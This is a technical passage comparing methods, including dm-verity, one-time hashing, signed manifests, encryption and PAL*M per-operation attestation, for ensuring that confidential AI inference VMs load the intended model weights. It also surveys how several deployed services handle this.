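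With fs-verity, operators don't have to decide in advance which parts of a model are likely to change. Two versions can share any file that stays the same, and composefs can cover all of a version's files with one digest. However, the VM has to mount a filesystem whose metadata the host can alter. This drawback outweighs the benefit for a service that changes its model twice a year, but fs-verity may suit one that adds adapters every day.

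### Root hashes with a trusted signature

The first two methods still need a new measurement for each version, but dm-verity's signature option avoids this by putting a trusted signer's public key in the measured VM image instead of a root hash. The developer signs the root hash of each new pack. At run time, the host can supply the pack, the root hash and the signature, and the startup program passes them to the kernel. As Khurana explains in the patch that added the option, the kernel checks the signature before it creates the virtual disk, and later reads work as usual.

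The VM can switch models without rebooting by opening a second dm-verity volume with another signed root hash and restarting only the inference server.

The Yocto Project, which provides tools for building custom Linux systems, warns that by default the kernel verifies a root hash's signature only if it receives one. A host could therefore omit the signature and supply any root hash. Adding `dm_verity.require_signatures=1` to the measured command line makes the kernel reject every unsigned dm-verity volume, including the VM's own system disk if it is unsigned.

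The keys the kernel trusts matter as much as the setting. By default, the kernel uses its built-in keyring, a set of trusted certificates fixed at compile time. It can also use a secondary keyring. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this keyring accepts new certificates at run time if a certificate already in it has signed them. The holder of one trusted key could therefore approve more signers without changing the launch measurement.

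In January 2026, Brauner proposed a separate keyring for dm-verity, so that a key trusted for disk images need not be trusted for anything else. Patocka accepted the patch (The Mail Archive, 2026). Startup software can add keys to this keyring and then seal it so that no more can be added. The keyring is sealed and unused by default, according to the Linux kernel's *test-dm-verity-keyring.sh*. In a confidential VM, the startup software must take the keys from measured files, because a host that could add its own key could sign its own weights.

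A signature on the root hash also does not cover the number of data blocks, the salt or the format version. If the host supplied these values along with the signed root hash, it could again present hash blocks as data. The startup program needs a trusted source for these values, such as a second signature over the whole identifying string.

Even with all of this in place, the measurement no longer shows which model is running. The host can choose any model the developer has ever signed, including a smaller one or a withdrawn one. Openwall's *Best practices for signature verifcation* (2026), a mailing list discussion, describes the same problem for programs, where a signed binary stays trusted and an attacker can therefore supply an older one. A stolen signing key would be worse, because the thief could approve any weights. A fixed root hash avoids this risk because it involves no signing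 key.

To identify the model, the VM has to record the root hash somewhere else, for example in a register that software can extend after boot. The customer's software then compares the reported root hash with a list of acceptable ones. The operator no longer has to publish new launch measurements for each model, but somebody still has to keep the list up to date and remove withdrawn models. Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025) propose a more flexible system for confidential VMs, in which policies govern attestation and configuration.

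## Other ways to fix which weights a service loads

With dm-verity, an operator must build an image for each version of a model and usually publish a new measurement. Other methods avoid some of that work, or provide something a root hash cannot, such as secrecy or evidence of who published the weights.

### Hashing a private copy once

The simplest alternative is to copy the weights into the confidential VM's private memory, hash them there, and compare the result with the expected hash. The host can't change private memory, so one check is enough if the server loads that same copy. The weights are then as safe from the host as with dm-verity, and the operator doesn't need a hash tree or special image.

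A startup program can fix which weights an unmodified inference server loads by copying the files to a RAM disk, a filesystem held in memory, then hashing the copies and pointing the server to them. Linux can move the contents of the usual kind of RAM disk to swap space when memory runs short, so the VM must not have swap space that the host can alter.

The main drawback is memory use. In Tinfoil's example VM for Gemma, a RAM disk holding the whole pack would leave only about 6 GB for everything else. The startup program can delete the copy once the weights are on the GPU, but the VM still needs enough memory to hold it during loading.

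A modified loader can avoid the full copy. It reads one piece at a time into private memory, adds it to a running hash and sends the same bytes to the GPU. The server answers no requests until the final hash matches. Until then, the loader is working with unverified data, and an altered file in a format that can run code, such as pickle, could take over the loader. dm-verity avoids this risk by withholding a bad block before any program sees it.

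Both methods hash about the same amount of data. An ordinary SHA-256 hash must process a file in order on one core, so a single very large file is slow to check. A model split into shards is faster to check because several cores can each hash a different file.

Hashing the weights once does not protect them if the server then loads a different copy. A3S's *TEE & Privacy* describes an inference server that hashes every model file at startup and does not start if any file fails the check. This is enough for files on a RAM disk, but not for files that the server reads again from the host's disk. Ordinary tests may not reveal the problem, because the second read of a small model usually comes from the page cache.

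The VM can compare the hash of the weights with one in its measured settings, or record it for customers to check. BlindLlama's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)* describes an early service that recorded the hash. The server stored hashes of its code, weights and connection certificate in TPM registers, and the customer's software compared the signed register values with the expected values. If the measured code computes and records the hashes correctly, such a record shows that the machine has read all the weights, which a dm-verity root hash in the launch measurement does not show.

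BlindLlama used a virtual TPM run by the cloud provider's hypervisor, so customers had to trust the provider. According to its documentation, Azure also did not yet vouch for the TPM's signing key, so customers could not confirm that the key belonged to a genuine Azure TPM.

### Signing the model files

A root hash identifies data but not its publisher. A signature from Google would show that Google released the Gemma weights, even if the files were downloaded from an untrustworthy website.

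*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends one signature for the whole model. The developer hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. A user verifies the signature, hashes the files they need and compares the results with the manifest. The coalition recommends the OpenSSF Model Signing format for this. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalog this way since March 2025.

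Signatures also make updates easy for users who trust the developer's key. The developer can sign other claims along with the hashes, such as a benchmark score or a description of the training data.

A signature check covers only the data the verifier read. The Coalition for Secure AI advises checking as late as possible, ideally just before loading the model from disk into memory. This helps against an intruder who needs time to replace a file, but a malicious host can still return genuine data to the verifier and altered data to the loader a moment later. Tinfoil gives this as its reason for not relying on signatures alone. Copying the files into private memory before checking them prevents this substitution, but uses as much memory as one-time hashing.

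For extremely large models, the coalition suggests hashing portions of files separately. In principle, a program could check each read against a signed list with one hash for every 4,096-byte block. For Gemma, that list would be 489 MB, and the program would have to verify all of it before trusting any entry, a step that a hash tree avoids.

An operator can use both methods. Whoever packs the model verifies the developer's signature once, and dm-verity then restricts the VM to the files that passed.

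### Putting the weights in the boot image

An operator could also ship the weights and the operating system as one VM image. Customers then check a single measurement, and nobody can pair the image with the wrong model. This suits a machine that always runs the same model and rarely needs an update.

Booting from a disk does not add its contents to the measurement. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* explains that attestation covers only what the machine loads into memory during boot. The image's builder therefore has to choose one of these arrangements:

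- Put the weights in the initrd, which the boot measurement covers in full. The VM then has to hold all 62.6 GB of Gemma in memory and hash it before Linux starts.
- Put the weights on the system disk, protect that disk with dm-verity and measure its root hash. The kernel then checks each read just as it does for a separate model pack, with the same effect on loading time.

Since the initrd is impractical for a large model, the choice is between one dm-verity volume holding both the operating system and the model, and a separate volume for each. Suppose a service offers ten models of 100 GB each and updates its operating system every month. With combined images, it would build 120 images a year, totaling 12 TB. With separate model packs, it would build ten packs totaling 1 TB, plus twelve much smaller system images.

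Separate packs also make audits easier. If one disk holds both the kernel and the weights, a security fix to the kernel changes the disk's root hash, and customers cannot tell from the new hash whether the weights have changed too.

### Encrypting the weights and controlling the key

Encryption is the only method here that keeps the weights secret from the host. Releasing the key only after attestation, as in NVIDIA's reference design, also lets the developer control which software can read them. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* applies the same idea to containers.

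The VM can detect tampering if the weights are encrypted with authenticated encryption, such as AES-GCM, but not with AES-XTS. Even with authenticated encryption, the format must tie each piece to its position and to one version of the model. Otherwise the host could swap genuine pieces or put back old ones undetected.

The threats NVIDIA lists for its design include a host administrator reading the VM's memory and attackers stealing weights or extracting keys, but not anyone altering the encrypted weights. A developer who follows the design should therefore choose a format that detects changes, or add dm-verity, as Tinfoil does for encrypted packs.

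Red Hat's work with Tinfoil uses container images that the developer encrypts and signs. In an experiment in Red Hat's *Confidential Inferencing*, a startup container copies the model image from a registry to a RAM disk inside the confidential container. If the VM verifies the signature and the image's hashes on that private copy, it gets the protection of one-time hashing as well as secrecy.

Decryption is faster than dm-verity: at the speeds Sommer and colleagues measured in a confidential VM, reading 62.6 GB would take about 15 seconds with AES-XTS and 25 with dm-verity. But key release gives the customer little evidence of which model is running. A valid report can show that the VM runs software the developer approved, but that software could decrypt any model whose key it receives. The customer needs a hash of the decrypted weights or has to trust the developer's key service.

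### Attesting a single operation

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) describes a system that produces evidence about one operation at a time, such as a fine-tuning run, a benchmark or a chat. A measured program in an Intel TDX VM hashes the inputs, runs the operation and hashes the outputs. The hardware then signs a report covering these hashes, the operation's name and a challenge from the requester. When the operation uses a GPU, the evidence also includes the GPU's attestation.

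For a chat answer, the hashes cover the prompt, the model, the tokenizer and the answer. The report therefore ties each answer to the weights that produced it, which a dm-verity root hash cannot do. An auditor can also link reports, for example to show that the model in a chat came from a specific fine-tuning run on a specific dataset.

PAL\*M normally keeps the weights in protected memory and hashes them there. Training datasets are often too large for that, so the program leaves them on disk and reads records in random order. The host could change a record between an initial hash and its use in training, so PAL\*M hashes each record as the program reads it. An ordinary running hash would give a different result for every order, so it uses a multiset hash instead:

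MSH = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n)  (mod q)

Here dᵢ is record number i, h is a function that turns its input into a number, and q is a 2,048-bit prime. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so reading records 2, 3 and 1 produces the same value as reading 1, 2 and 3. Including the record's number stops the host from returning record 3 when the program asks for record 2.

PAL\*M produces a hash that someone compares with the expected value afterwards, so a training run can finish on altered data before anyone notices. dm-verity rejects an altered block when it is read. It can check blocks in any order because each has a fixed place in the hash tree, but someone has to prepare the dataset as an image first.

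The measured costs, compared with the same work in a TDX VM without PAL\*M, were:

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, dataset in memory | 401.60 min | 401.65 min | 0.01% |
| Training GPT-2, dataset on disk | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 6% |
| Computing dataset statistics, dataset on disk | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 74% |
| Single-answer test, Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
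| Session of 50 prompts, Llama 3.1 8B | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 13% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report lower percentages because they divide the extra time by the total time with PAL\*M. The multiset hash took about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record, which slows training slightly but a quick calculation considerably. A SHA-256 hash of a 4 KB block takes about four microseconds, so dm-verity would use far less processor time even if each record needed several hashes.

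Hashing the 15 GB of weights took about 27 seconds, which was most of the extra time in the chat tests. At that rate, hashing a 62.6 GB model would take nearly two minutes. A service that produced a report for every answer would have to hash the weights once and reuse the result while the weights stayed in protected memory.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Protection after the check | Memory needed | Effect on start-up | Changing the model | What a client can confirm |
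|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dm-verity volume | The kernel checks every later disk read | No full copy required | Hashing during loading | New pack, usually a new measurement | The volume can supply only these weights |
| One-time hash | Complete if the server uses the private copy | A full copy, or a buffer with a modified loader | Hashing before the first answer | New expected hash | The measured code found this hash |
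| Signed files | None for later reads from the host's disk | No full copy for the check alone | Hashing before loading | New signature | The measured code accepts this publisher's files |
| Weights in the boot image | Same as a dm-verity volume, if on the system disk | No full copy required | Hashing during loading | New image of the whole system | One measurement covers the system and model |
| Encrypted weights | Depends on the encryption format | Depends on the loader | Key request and decryption | New encrypted files, possibly a new key | Approved software can receive the key |
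| PAL\*M | Complete for weights in protected memory | The whole model | Hashing the model, then signing a report | New expected hash | This operation used these weights |

One-time hashing is a reasonable substitute for dm-verity, and easier to explain, if the operator has enough memory and one fixed set of files. dm-verity is better when the VM cannot hold a full copy of the files in memory, or when the operator wants to protect an unmodified server that may read the disk again.

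### What deployed services do

Several confidential inference services use dm-verity for the operating system, but few explain how they fix the weights. In a post last updated in June 2026, Tinfoil said it had not seen another provider offer weights that customers can verify on each request. Other services' documentation mostly fits that claim, although Cohere may be an exception.

Cohere's encrypted Model Vault, which is in beta, runs its models in confidential VMs. According to Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*, the measured kernel command line includes the system disk's dm-verity root hash. On AMD machines, another TPM register covers a policy that limits which containers may run. Cohere's *Security Model* lists the components a customer must trust, including the container images, but does not list the weights separately.

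Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* states that any change to the model changes the measurements. That would be true if the weights were inside a container image that the policy identifies by hash, or if the measured settings contained a hash of separate weight files. Cohere does not say which applies. A customer who needs to know exactly which weights are loaded should ask Cohere which measured value depends on them and how to recompute it.

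Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* (2024) describes a similar design, with a system disk under dm-verity and a measured policy that lists the permitted container images and their settings. A key service checks these measurements before it gives a VM the key that decrypts customers' prompts. Microsoft can update the service at any time if it first records the new version in a public ledger. Customers can therefore confirm that a version is on record, but the design does not have them choose one version and reject the rest.

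The Azure service started with Whisper, a speech recognition model that Microsoft still lists. Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing Preview* says that attestation covers all the software in the VM, including the Whisper container. If the container image holds the weights, the policy fixes them too. A much larger model would be awkward to distribute in a container image, and Microsoft's description of the design doesn't mention a separate check for weights stored elsewhere.

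Confer lists Ubuntu, NVIDIA drivers, vLLM, a Java runtime and dm-verity as the contents of its VM image. Anyone can rebuild the image and compare it with the signed measurements. The list does not include model weights, so a customer cannot determine which model vLLM loads from the system disk's root hash alone.

Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs containers inside confidential VMs, lets operators deliver weights without a dm-verity volume. According to NVIDIA, the VM downloads and unpacks container images inside its encrypted environment, where the host cannot alter the model files. This resembles one-time hashing if the unpacked files stay in private memory. If they are too large for that memory and the VM puts them on the host's disk, that disk needs its own protection. In a similar system for vLLM, presented in a session at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026),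 the VM decrypts the weights only after attestation.

According to Edgeless Systems' *Privatemode AI*, the company publishes the source code of every trusted component of its Privatemode service, with a reproducible build. The customer's software verifies the service before sending data. Edgeless Systems explained that in version 1.2 of Continuum, Privatemode's predecessor, the operating system was fixed and measured, but the model's owner supplied the model from outside. Privatemode may handle weights differently now, so a customer can check its current measured settings for a hash of the weights.

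In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar independently verified part of the attestation chain at Venice, a company that offers encrypted AI chats. He found that the measurements did not cover the serving software or the model weights. The attestation gave customers evidence about the gateway that handled their requests, but not about which model answered them.

Chutes, a platform for running AI models, checks its container files with challenges instead of a fixed root hash. A validator sends a random value, and the server must compute digests that depend on both that value and the files. This prevents the server from replaying an old answer. The server could still keep genuine files to answer challenges and load different ones, unless something ties the files being checked to the files being loaded. Chutes also computes a verification hash for each token the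 model generates, linked to a named Hugging Face model, which is meant to verify the model in use. Both components are closed source, so outsiders cannot inspect how well they work.
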